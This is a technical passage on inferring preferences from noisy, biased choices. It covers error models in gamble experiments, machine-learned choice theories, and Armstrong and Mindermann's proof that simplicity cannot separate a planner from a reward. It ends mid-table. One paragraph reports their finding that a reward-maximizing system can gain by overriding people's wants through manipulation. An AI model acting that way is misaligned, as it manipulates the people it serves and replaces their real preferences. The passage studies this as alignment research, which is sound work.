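Asking the same question twice gives direct evidence about noise. Stott tabulates eight studies of choices between gambles in which people changed their answers to between 12% and 33% of repeated questions. If a person errs independently with probability e each time, they change their answer with probability 2e(1 − e), so changing 25% of answers implies an error rate of about 15%.

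In one of these studies the rate ranged from 0 to 40% across questions, which counts against a constant slip rate. Stott illustrates why by noting that choosing between a 40% chance of £40 and a 50% chance of £30 is hard, while choosing between a 5% chance of £40 and a 95% chance of £30 is easy. But slips also occur. Stott reports that Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden improved on both theories by adding a slip rate to probit noise. In their fitted model, the rate of reversals caused by slips fell from 11% at the start of the experiment to 1.4% at the end, so people seemed to be learning.

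Reversals also limit how well any model can fit. With a slip rate of 15%, even the true model needs 0.60 bits per choice, which is equivalent to giving every observed choice a probability of 0.66. Stott's benchmark of 0.75, which he chose because people repeat about 75% of their answers, is too demanding. Even if the person tossed a coin on half the questions and never erred on the others, which also gives a reversal rate of 25%, the figure would be only 0.71. The median in his experiment was 0.66, which is better than his benchmark suggests, although testing a model on the same choices used to fit it always overstates its accuracy somewhat.

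Repetition can't reveal a bias. Someone who overrates long shots will overrate them both times.

### Errors and the strength of a preference

Without a theory of error, an analyst can only count the answers that a theory of choice allows. Suppose a theory allows just two records for ten questions, all left or all right. Hey observes that many people would consider one left and nine rights closer to the theory than a record that alternates between left and right, though a simple count treats both as violations. If the person prefers right and slips 10% of the time, the first record takes 4.7 bits to encode and the second takes 17.4. A fair-coin model needs 10 bits for either record, so only the second counts against the theory.

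The theory of error also determines how much the choices reveal about utilities. Hey points out that with a constant slip rate, the likelihood is a step function of the utilities, because it changes only when a change in the utilities reverses the preferred answer to some question. The choices can then show which option the person prefers in each question, but they give no further information about how strongly the person prefers it. Under the logit rule, the strength of the preference can be inferred from the frequency of mistakes.

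This also affects the penalty, because the Fisher information about the utilities is zero between the steps, so the Wallace-Freeman formula doesn't apply. A two-part message can instead state the preferred answers directly, and it doesn't need to distinguish between utilities that imply the same answers.

### Theories of risky choice

Economists have studied these problems mostly with gambles. Expected utility theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results. In 1994, one issue of *Econometrica* included two comparisons of this theory with its rivals. In one of them, *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) asked 100 questions on two occasions and compared the theories using likelihood ratio tests and AIC. The experiment had 80 subjects, and Orme and Hey fitted 11 theories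 to each subject separately (Harrison and Rutström, 2009, *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*).

Fitting a model separately to each person multiplies the number of parameters by the number of people. With 80 people, a model with one more parameter than expected utility has 80 more in total. For those 80 parameters, AIC would add a penalty of 115 bits across the whole experiment, and BIC, using each person's 200 choices as the sample size, would add about 306.

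*The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Camerer and Harless, 1994) presents a maximum likelihood method whose test statistics can be added up across studies. Camerer and Harless assumed a constant slip rate, while Orme and Hey used probit noise. Hey later described two main differences between the papers, their choice of error theory and their definition of the "best" theory.

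Stott varied the theory of error and the theory of preference together. He gave 96 people at the University of Warwick 90 choices between gambles with nominal prizes of up to £40,000. At the end, each person played one of their chosen gambles for at most £5. He tested cumulative prospect theory, which adds probability weighting to a curve for the value of money. Stott combined eight value curves, eight weighting functions and four theories of error into 256 models, fitted each model to each person's choices, and ranked the models for each person by AIC.

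The four theories of error have one parameter each, so AIC ranks them by fit alone. On average, logit noise took 6.9 fewer bits per person than a constant slip rate, and Luce's ratio rule took one bit fewer than logit. The theory of error also changed which value curve came out ahead. This table gives average ranks, with Prelec's one-parameter weighting throughout, and lower ranks are better:

| Value of a prize x | Logit noise | Luce's ratio rule |
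|---|---|---|
| Power curve, x^a | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| Logarithmic curve, ln(a + x) | 56.7 | 53.3 |

An analyst who assumes logit noise would report a power curve, and one who assumes ratio noise would report a logarithmic one. The number of parameters can't explain the reversal, because each of the four models has three. The logarithmic curve's lead is small, however, and Stott doesn't test whether it could be due to chance.

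### When a bias and a preference look the same

A bias parameter can also make up for a poor utility function. In Stott's experiment, Prelec's two-parameter weighting function ranked above the one-parameter version on average, but only because of the two worst value curves, the straight line and the quadratic. The one-parameter version did better with the other six. With the two worst curves, the second parameter was partly compensating for the wrong utilities, so it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about how people perceive probability.

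Distorting probabilities can affect how a person ranks gambles in exactly the same way as having a different taste for money. Suppose each gamble gives a chance p of a prize x and otherwise nothing, and the person values it at p^r x^a, where r describes the distortion of probabilities and a describes the taste for money. The ranking of any two such gambles depends only on r/a. A person with r = 2 and a = 1 values money in proportion to its amount but underrates every chance. This person ranks the gambles exactly as someone with r = 1 and a = 0.5 does, who doesn't distort probabilities.

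Under Luce's ratio rule, no number of choices between such gambles can distinguish these two people, because doubling ε for the second gives both people the same choice probabilities. Under the logit rule the probabilities differ, but only because the rule assumes that noise is constant on the scale of value, so the apparent evidence about bias would come from that assumption. Gambles with two prizes above zero provide better evidence, and two thirds of Stott's questions included such a gamble.

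### Searching for a choice model automatically

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) let neural networks learn the parts of a theory that economists usually specify by hand. For expected utility, a network learns the shape of the utility curve but must still multiply each utility by its probability and add the results. In less restricted classes of theory, the network also learns the probability weighting, or the value of one gamble can depend on the other.

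The data covered 9,831 choice problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier set. Peterson and colleagues trained each model on about 9,000 problems and measured its squared error on about 1,000 others, averaged over 50 runs. This cross-validation took the place of an explicit complexity penalty. They also reported how often each model predicted the majority choice:

| Class of theory | Majority choice correct |
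|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned utility and weighting | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network that sees both gambles | 84.81% |

With about as many problems as earlier experiments had, theories designed by people predicted better than the more flexible learned ones, but the order reversed as the training set grew. Extra flexibility didn't always help, even with all the data. One contextual model had twice as many parameters as the unrestricted network but didn't improve on simpler contextual models.

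The mixture of theories combines two utility curves and two weighting functions, and neural networks that take both gambles as input determine how much each contributes. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts that people choose the worse gamble with a fixed probability. People make some mistakes even in the easiest choices, and noise that disappears as the utility gap widens can't explain them.

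The best predictor is less useful for finding out what people want. In the unrestricted network, a gamble has no utility of its own, because the prediction depends on the alternative. To recover a utility function, the analyst must decide which effects of the alternative are errors, and this can't be determined from the prediction error on unseen problems. The networks also learned from the share of people who chose each gamble, so apparent noise in one person's choices may be disagreement between people.

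### Inferring biases and preferences together

An analyst who suspects a bias can infer it at the same time as the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for simulated people who walk through a small town to find a meal. Each person has utilities, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a noise level, and possibly a tendency to discount hyperbolically. A utility at delay d is multiplied by

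1 / (1 + kd)

where k is the strength of discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days in advance, the same two payments are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110.

A naive discounter doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does. Suppose both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. The naive person takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and goes in for a doughnut. The sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. If noise were the only explanation, either walk would be an unlikely series of random turns.

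Evans and colleagues put uniform priors on all the unknowns and calculate their joint posterior distribution, so a bias parameter is implicitly penalized just as it is in the marginal likelihood. In one example, the person eats doughnuts on two of three occasions, yet the model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. A model that does not allow for time inconsistency infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

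If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, 0.59 corresponds to only about half a bit of evidence for the café. The figure depends on the prior for noise and rises if the analyst considers a high noise level less likely. Three walks are very little data for a model with an immediate and a delayed utility for each restaurant, a type of discounter, a discount strength and a noise level.

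Evans and colleagues also showed the naive and sophisticated walks to 120 people, who had already seen the walker go to the café twice. People rated several explanations, giving the highest scores to yielding to temptation for the naive walk and avoiding temptation for the sophisticated one. The model's inferences are therefore somewhat like those of human observers. The experiment couldn't test whether the model or the people got the preferences right, because the walkers were invented.

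### Errors from limited perception

Some apparent biases may result from sensible decisions based on noisy perceptions. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) gives an example with city trips. Suppose 70% of people prefer Paris and 30% London, with free coffee on both trips. When the organizer adds a London trip without coffee, 40% choose London with coffee. Under the logit rule, a new option can only reduce the shares of the existing ones.

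Their model builds on earlier work by Andrew Howes and colleagues. In it, a person has a stable utility function but perceives each option's utility with random error. The person also compares the options one attribute at a time, judging which is better or whether they are about equal, and sometimes gets this wrong. The person combines both kinds of evidence by Bayesian inference and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee is at least as good as London without it on every attribute, which is evidence that its utility is high.

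The theory of error has one parameter for the noise in perceived utilities, one for mistaken comparisons, and, for each attribute, a tolerance within which values seem equal. Exact probabilities would take too long to calculate, so De Peuter and colleagues train two neural networks to approximate them. The first estimates the expected utilities from simulated perceptions, and the second predicts the resulting choices.

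They compared this model with the logit rule and with the linear context logit, in which the weight of each feature shifts with the average features of the options on offer. The shifts need a square table of parameters, which has 36 entries for six features and 441 for 21. A third model combined the two approaches. The table shows how many bits each saved, compared with the logit rule, on choices that the analysts had held out of the fit:

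| Choices | Perception model | Linear context logit | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 53 | 29 | 53 |
| Voting districts, judged for compactness | 88 | 183 | 225 |
| Cars | 133 | 179 | 100 |
| Rental properties | 4,644 | 4,308 | 6,524 |

Neither theory of error was best in every case. The linear context logit did best on cars, where De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few sets of options to train their networks well. The perception model did better when data were scarce. In a test with 25 selected questions for each of 75 people, it predicted the remaining choices of rental properties better from the first question on than the logit rule and the linear context logit did.

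The voting districts also allowed a test of the inferred utilities, because some people had ranked six sets of districts separately. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Model | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | 0.162 | 58% |
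| Linear context logit | 0.286 | 64% |
| Combined model | 0.525 | 76% |
| Perception model | 0.622 | 81% |

On these districts, the linear context logit saved twice as many bits as the perception model but recovered the preferences much less well, so encoding the choices in fewer bits didn't mean more accurate utilities. The two results aren't fully comparable, because De Peuter and colleagues penalized the error parameters when they inferred the rankings but not when they measured the fit. They say the penalty was essential for inferring utilities that agreed with the rankings. The perception model's penalty was a prior based on their knowledge of the model, while the linear context logit got a generic L1 penalty, so some of the difference in how well the models recovered preferences may come from the better prior.

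### Whether bias does more harm than noise

A common argument is that bias is more dangerous than noise because random errors in both directions average out as choices accumulate, while a consistent error looks the same as a preference. If a model leaves out the bias, the error ends up in its utility estimates.

Suppose a café's menu always lists coffee first, and a customer favours whatever comes first by 0.5 noise levels. The customer's real utility gap between coffee and tea is 0.25 noise levels, but the choices imply a gap of 0.75. After 200 choices, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15. Collecting 20,000 choices reduces the standard error to 0.015 but leaves the estimate three times too large.

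A complexity penalty makes this outcome more likely, because it excludes menu order while the order never varies, as it did the brakes in the car sales. If the café puts tea first half the time, coffee's expected share is 68% when it is first and 44% when it is second. In 200 choices with these shares, the order parameter saves 8.6 bits, enough to justify including it under AIC, MML or BIC. But we still can't tell from the data that the order effect is an error, because a model in which the customer really values the first item on the menu fits equally well and is just as short.

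Noise averages out only if the model has the right kind of noise. Random slips that the model omits can make strong preferences look much weaker than they are. Suppose a person follows the logit rule but presses the wrong button 2% of the time, and the analyst fits a logit model without slips. Even with unlimited data, the analyst would estimate a real utility gap of 1 as 0.95, and a real gap of 6 as 3.8.

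A wrong theory of error distorts the inferred gap more when the choices are more lopsided. A small error in the assumed choice probability p changes the gap, measured in noise levels, by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times that error. An error of one percentage point shifts the gap by 0.04 when p is 0.5 and by 0.7 when p falls from 0.99 to 0.98, and the effect grows without limit as p approaches 1. If all the probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.9, the error in the gap is at most about 11 times the error in the probability.

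Close choices protect the analyst against slips but not against menu-order bias, which adds half a noise level to the gap whether the choice is close or lopsided. Varying the order of the menu protects against this bias, provided the analyst has thought of order as a possible cause.

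## Why simplicity alone cannot identify a reward function

An analyst can read many patterns besides menu order equally well as a preference or as an error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour never determines a unique split between what a person wants and how the person pursues it. It also argues that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't settle which split is right.

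### Planner-reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann consider reward functions R with values between −1 and 1, and policies π that always take the same action in the same state. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. The pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. They note that the setting can also represent pseudo-random policies, so the result also applies to noisy choices.

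They assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arose. Such an analyst can predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching. What remains is to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function, and here they prove a theorem:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

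Suppose the planner p, which maps reward functions to policies, returns the observed policy π for every reward function. Then every reward function is compatible with the observed behavior. If someone drinks coffee every morning, that behavior is compatible with a reward for coffee, a reward for tea, or a reward for something unrelated, such as standing on one leg.

Older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. The choice of reward scale is harmless, and an analyst can remove others by observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments. Extra environments don't remove this ambiguity, because the planner in the proof can reproduce the person's behaviour in all of them.

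A policy's regret, the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function, can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann carry over a result from Everitt and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which the policy's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, suppose an assistant serves coffee with probability q and tea otherwise, and serving the wrong drink causes a loss of 1. The expected loss is 1 − q if the person wants coffee and q if the person wants tea, and one of these is always at least ½.

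### Three degenerate pairs

A complexity penalty might exclude the planner in the proof, which looks contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that no such penalty excludes.

The indifferent planner p_π returns π for every reward function. They combine it with a reward of zero everywhere.

The greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π assigns 1 to the action that the person's policy π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. Given R_π, p_g always takes the same action as the person, so p_g(R_π) = π.

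The third pair negates both the planner and the reward function of the second. The negative of a planner p is the planner −p defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so the anti-greedy planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given −R_π, it also returns π, because the two minus signs cancel.

| Pair | The coffee drinker in words | Actions that count as mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Wants nothing and drinks coffee out of habit | None |
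| (p_g, R_π) | Wants only to do whatever they in fact do | None |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Wants not to do whatever they do, and fails every time | All |

A helper who believed either of the first two pairs would see nothing to improve, and one who believed the third would try to reverse everything the person does. The zero reward even passes the usual test of optimality, since every policy is optimal when no action has a reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists it as a trivial solution of the standard problem.

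### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a given programming language. This code length does not restrict the model class, because every program is a candidate. No algorithm can calculate it in general, but mathematicians can still prove that two objects have similar complexity.

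Take any pair (p, R) that is compatible with the policy, and the shortest program that outputs it. Now extend this program. First apply p to R, which gives π. Then turn π into the indifferent planner and attach a zero reward, or turn it into R_π and attach the greedy planner. Negating both parts of the second result gives the third pair. The instructions for these steps are the same for every person, however complicated their behaviour. If they never add more than c bits, then for each degenerate pair

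K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. The inequality holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest one, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small. Most programming languages should qualify, since the steps involve only applying a function, searching a list for its largest item, and changing a sign.

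A similar argument applies to sign reversal. If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, then so is (−p, −R), and their complexities differ by at most c. So any account in which a person pursues R imperfectly has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

The greedy pair is slow to run, because its planner compares all the actions and has to run the whole policy again to check the reward of each one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider measures that add a program's running time, or the logarithm of it, to its length. They sketch a proof that the indifferent pair still comes close to the minimum, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two degenerate pairs also come close if the planner can read the reward function's source code, since it can then find the policy there and run it once. Penalizing only the planner or only the reward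 function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part.

### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would endorse is much longer than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments for this, but the proof doesn't establish it.

The first argument is that human error is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they offered for goods. An endorsed pair must specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and how much of each offer was a mistake. The second argument is that judgements about rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, some people changed their minds about which gamble was rational after hearing an argument. Specifying one pair therefore takes extra information about whose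 judgement it follows. The third argument is that people have looked for centuries for a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

A critic can accept the proof and still reject the conjecture. Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy works by running the endorsed planner on the endorsed reward function. Each degenerate pair then consists of that program plus a wrapper, so the endorsed pair is the shortest, and an analyst who follows Occam's razor will find it. On this view the first argument is beside the point, because the policy is just as complicated as the endorsed pair. The critic can add that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A theory with no initial conditions and a single law, "this exact history happens", is also only a few bits longer than the best theory, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of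 nature, even though physicists also searched for those laws for centuries.

The best answer to the critic is that anyone who has the endorsed pair can calculate both the policy and a detailed map of how much the person loses through error in each state. The endorsed pair is therefore at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. For the degenerate pairs, the map is trivial, as the table shows. If no short routine derives the detailed map from the policy, the endorsed pair must be longer than the policy, and so longer than the degenerate pairs. The critic can reply that such a routine may exist, since nobody has proved otherwise.

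The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks because physicists mostly want predictions, and every compatible planner-reward pair makes the same ones. The Alignment Forum essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* states that people attribute preferences in this sense to find out what would satisfy someone, not to better predict that person's behavior. Even if the critic is right about the endorsed pair, its sign-reversed version is at most c bits longer.

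### How much the constant matters

Whether a difference of "at most c bits" is small depends on how it is used. Under a simplicity prior, a program's probability halves with each extra bit. If negating both parts of a pair takes two more 8-bit characters, the prior favors the original pair over the negated one by 2^16 to 1, or about 65,000 to 1, which most people would consider strong enough odds to act on.

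But these odds come from the programming language. A language with a built-in instruction for finding the smallest item in a list, but none for the largest, could give similar odds in favour of the negated pair. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could even design a language in which the endorsed pair is the single symbol 0. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. This matters little in ordinary statistics, because enough data will outweigh any constant. Here all the candidates fit the data equally well, so the constant decides the result.

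The published NeurIPS (2018) reviews of the submitted version include a similar complaint. One reviewer asked for an upper bound on the constant, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it. The same reviewer thought the paper hadn't justified its assumption that the endorsed pair is complex, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the score. The reviewer also recommended giving more space to simplicity and less to the first theorem, which closely resembles the result of Everitt and colleagues. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people. That is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but not of the proof, which needs no human data.

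### The coffee drinker who wants tea

In Model 1, the coffee drinker prefers coffee to tea by 0.75 noise levels and noisily maximizes utility. Reversing both parts gives a person who prefers tea by 0.75 noise levels and noisily minimizes utility. In a third model, the person has no preference, only a habit of choosing coffee 68% of the time.

| Account | Utility gap, coffee minus tea | Probability of coffee | Bits for the 200 choices | Bits for the parameter |
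|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee, noisily maximizes | 0.75 | 1/(1 + exp(−gap)) = 0.68 | 180.9 | 3.85 |
| Likes tea, noisily minimizes | −0.75 | 1/(1 + exp(gap)) = 0.68 | 180.9 | 3.85 |
| No preference, coffee habit | 0 | 0.68, a property of the habit | 180.9 | 3.85 |

Every possible record has the same likelihood under the first account as under the second. The two accounts also have the same Fisher information, 43.6, because it depends on the square of the log-likelihood's derivative with respect to the gap, and squaring removes the sign. Under the uniform prior on the coffee probability, the best cells therefore have the same width and the messages the same length.

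Only a prior over planners separates the maximizing planner from the minimizing one. An analyst who thinks that people are 1,000 times as likely to maximize as to minimize needs log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 more bits to name the minimizing planner. This advantage stays at about 10 bits however many choices are recorded, whereas the evidence for a separate evening parameter grew from 2.4 bits to 9.6 as the record grew from 200 choices to 800. Ten bits are plenty for deciding what to serve, but they come entirely from the analyst's prior.

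The difference between morning and evening has the same ambiguity. Model 2's gaps are 1.03 noise levels in the morning and 0.48 in the evening. The person may want coffee less in the evening, or may want it just as much but make a systematic error, such as falsely believing that coffee after six ruins sleep, which lowers the evening gap by 0.55. The second explanation also has two parameters, a taste and an error. Replacing the evening gap with the taste minus the error leaves the determinant of the Fisher information matrix unchanged, so with corresponding priors the messages are again equally long. If getting coffee in the evening takes extra effort equivalent to 0.75 noise levels, an assistant should make that effort only under the second explanation, where the coffee is worth 1.03 noise levels to the person rather than 0.48.

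The problem is more serious when a system can change the person's behaviour as well as observe it. For example, someone might buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. One pair compatible with this behaviour describes a rational person who now wants the product, and another describes a person whose wants are unchanged but whose planning the advertisement has overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximizes expected reward can gain by overriding people even when it assigns the first account a low probability, if it can choose new wants that are easy enough to satisfy.

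### Restricted classes and all programs

This problem did not arise with the penalties in earlier sections because the analyst had already restricted the candidates. The logit rule, for example, includes the assumption that higher utility makes a choice more likely.

Suppose a person walks to a goal on each of ten maps. Each map has 100 squares, and on each square the person can move in four directions or stay. A table of the person's actions on every square takes 232 bits per map, or 2,322 in total. Specifying the goal square takes 6.6 bits per map. If a planner that finds shortest paths takes 500 bits, the planner and the ten goals together take 566. If these are the only two candidates, a simplicity criterion selects the planner and goals, which are shorter by more than 1,700 bits.

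The set of all programs also contains an indifferent planner that habitually follows the routes a shortest-path program would take to those ten squares, combined with a reward of zero. This combination takes 566 bits plus a short wrapper, so nearly all of the advantage disappears. Simplicity therefore gives strong evidence that the walks follow a pattern with one special square per map, but almost no evidence that the person wants to be on that square.

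An analyst who leaves the third program off the list makes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is a belief, not drawn from observation alone, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They argue that everyone relies on such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong, and they couldn't reach that agreement from behaviour and simplicity alone.

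### What stays open when the planner is fixed

Formal results from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern analysts who have already chosen a planner. The usual choice is the logit rule applied to long-run values, with a known discount factor γ and known effects of each action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes exactly what remains unknown. Two reward functions r and r′ produce the same choice probabilities if and only if

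r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where Φ is some function that gives each state a number, and E[Φ(s′)] is its expected value in the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit as a theorem and credits it to work from 2002 and 2021.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 10 inside a café and 0 outside. The new reward function adds 9 for entering, subtracts 1 for each further step inside, and subtracts 10 for leaving. After discounting, these amounts cancel however long the visit lasts, so they don't affect what the person does. They could matter if the café closed or its door led somewhere else. Economists often want to predict behavior after such changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under very high taxes in order to predict the effects of lower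 ones.

Analysts usually pick one reward function from each equivalent set with a normalization rule, such as setting one action's reward to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes this rule and simplifies the calculation. It also warns that the result may not be the person's own reward function if the person doesn't choose as the model assumes. The logarithm of the choice probability is another equivalent reward function. It sets an action's reward to minus its code length, so the person wants to do whatever they are likely to do, as in a noisy version of R_π.

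*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that, with more than one decision maker, it can be impossible to recover the exact reward function from a single fixed pair of policies. It instead looks for a reward function that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour, and assumes the players are at least approximately optimal. None of these results weakens the 2018 theorem, because each starts from an assumption about the planner.

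If the analyst knows the planner, irrationality can even help identify the reward function. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so only the optimist's path reveals which reward is larger.

### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume less about the planner and learn the rest. They simulated 12 kinds of people walking through 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and each kind had a version with logit noise. They used a neural network to model the planner.

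Shah and colleagues' first method assumes that the analyst knows the rewards in some tasks. They trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other mazes until the predicted behaviour matched the observed behaviour. Their second method assumes only that people are close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. For comparison, they also ran the joint adjustment without first training the network to imitate the planner.

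The table shows the share of the maximum reward someone would obtain by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the perfect planner's next action after the walls moved.

| Method | Reward, average of 12 kinds of people | Reward, perfect planner | Actions predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly, then fixed | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
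| Network trained on logit noise, then fixed | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Joint learning from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint learning without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Joint learning without the near-optimal start predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The exact formula was the best at recovering the perfect planner's rewards, even though it predicted actions worst. Several actions are often equally good, which limits any method's accuracy, but the experiment still shows that predicting actions well is weak evidence that the inferred rewards are right.

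Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning the planner is smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a network. That is true for the six kinds of people without noise, for whom the exact formula recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% of the reward. It did much worse for most of the noisy ones, recovering less than 10% for two of them, so the learned planners recovered more of the reward on average.

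Assuming that people are nearly rational rules out the sign reversal and introduces little error in easy tasks. The assumption is least reliable in hard tasks, where people need the most help, because someone who consistently fails will seem to want to fail.

Tasks with known rewards provide evidence that accumulates. Suppose the coffee drinker can buy identical cups at two prices and takes the cheaper one 19 times out of 20. If the planner has a 5% error rate, maximizing explains these purchases 76 bits better than minimizing does, and more purchases would widen the gap. This assumes that the person wants to pay less, which the purchases can't prove, and that they choose between drinks in the same way as between prices. Shah and colleagues consider the second assumption very strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks. They also used only simulated demonstrators.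 *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour that may be suboptimal in any way, but it too needs training examples with known rewards.

### Asking the person, or looking inside

An analyst can also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. If the coffee drinker says, "I wanted coffee last night but was too tired to make it", the evening tea looks like an error. Such answers can distinguish wants from errors in cases where drink choices alone never will.

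What people say about their preferences is also behaviour, however. A model in which the person has no preferences but habitually makes such statements fits both the interview and the choices, so the analyst has to assume that the person is sincere and has some insight into their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases and that the order of questions changes how they describe their values, so their answers may depend partly on the interview.

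The process that produces a choice is a further source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in the hand. She may be trying to win money, judging Bob's hand from the cards on the table, or trying to flatter Bob by losing to him, judging his hand from his confidence. Her action fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

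If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could settle the question by reading her code. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and plays if it is above one half. The other calculates it from Bob's behaviour and plays if it is below one half. But this works only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that chance. With a human Alice, the analyst would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain and justify that interpretation, which requires further assumptions.

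### Utility functions for physical objects

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts further back, with a world that doesn't come already divided into agents and surroundings. His models are cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by fixed rules. For any structure in the grid, he defines the probability that it has the utility function u by Bayes' theorem:

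P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

P(u) is a simplicity prior over utility functions. P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would pick this structure. If many structures would serve u equally well, each gets a small share of the probability. For example, entropy rises almost everywhere, so its rise around a particular structure is little evidence that the structure's goal is to increase entropy.

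This approach also covers objects that nobody would call agents. Oesterheld expects meaningless structures to get high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which represent not caring. The likelihood includes near-rationality by definition, which settles the sign of the utility function, so a structure that reliably produces coffee counts as evidence for wanting coffee rather than wanting its absence.

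The greedy pair is harder to exclude. In bits, the formula gives the length of a two-part message that describes a utility function and then the structure given that function. Suppose the utility function is 1 if this exact structure exists at this moment and 0 otherwise. The prior penalizes such tailor-made functions, as Oesterheld expects, but describing this one takes only about as many bits as the shortest description of the structure, and the second part of the message then takes almost none. If a short program can calculate the likelihood, no other utility function can make the total much shorter.

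Oesterheld lists further obstacles. Nobody can compute the simplicity prior, and applying the method to the real world would require information about every particle. The likelihood also needs a precise account of rational choice, on which decision theorists disagree.

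## Many people with few choices each

The coffee drinker made 200 choices, but surveys and annotation projects more often collect a few choices from each of many people, who may want different things. Suppose 100 colleagues each choose between coffee and tea ten times. Seventy choose coffee with probability 0.8 and thirty with probability 0.2, but the analyst sees only their choices.

### Three ways to describe a population

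The analyst can fit one utility function to everybody, fit a separate one to each person, or sort people into a few types with one utility function each. With types, the message must also give each person's type. If m of the N people belong to the smaller of two types, and every size was equally likely beforehand, this takes

bits for membership = log₂(N + 1) + log₂(N choose m)

The first term gives the type's size and the second gives its members. The table uses uniform priors on the coffee probabilities and assumes that the message assigns everyone to the correct type.

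| Description | Bits for membership | Bits for the parameters | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function for all | 0 | 5 | 958 | 963 |
| One for each person | 0 | 195 | 639 | 834 |
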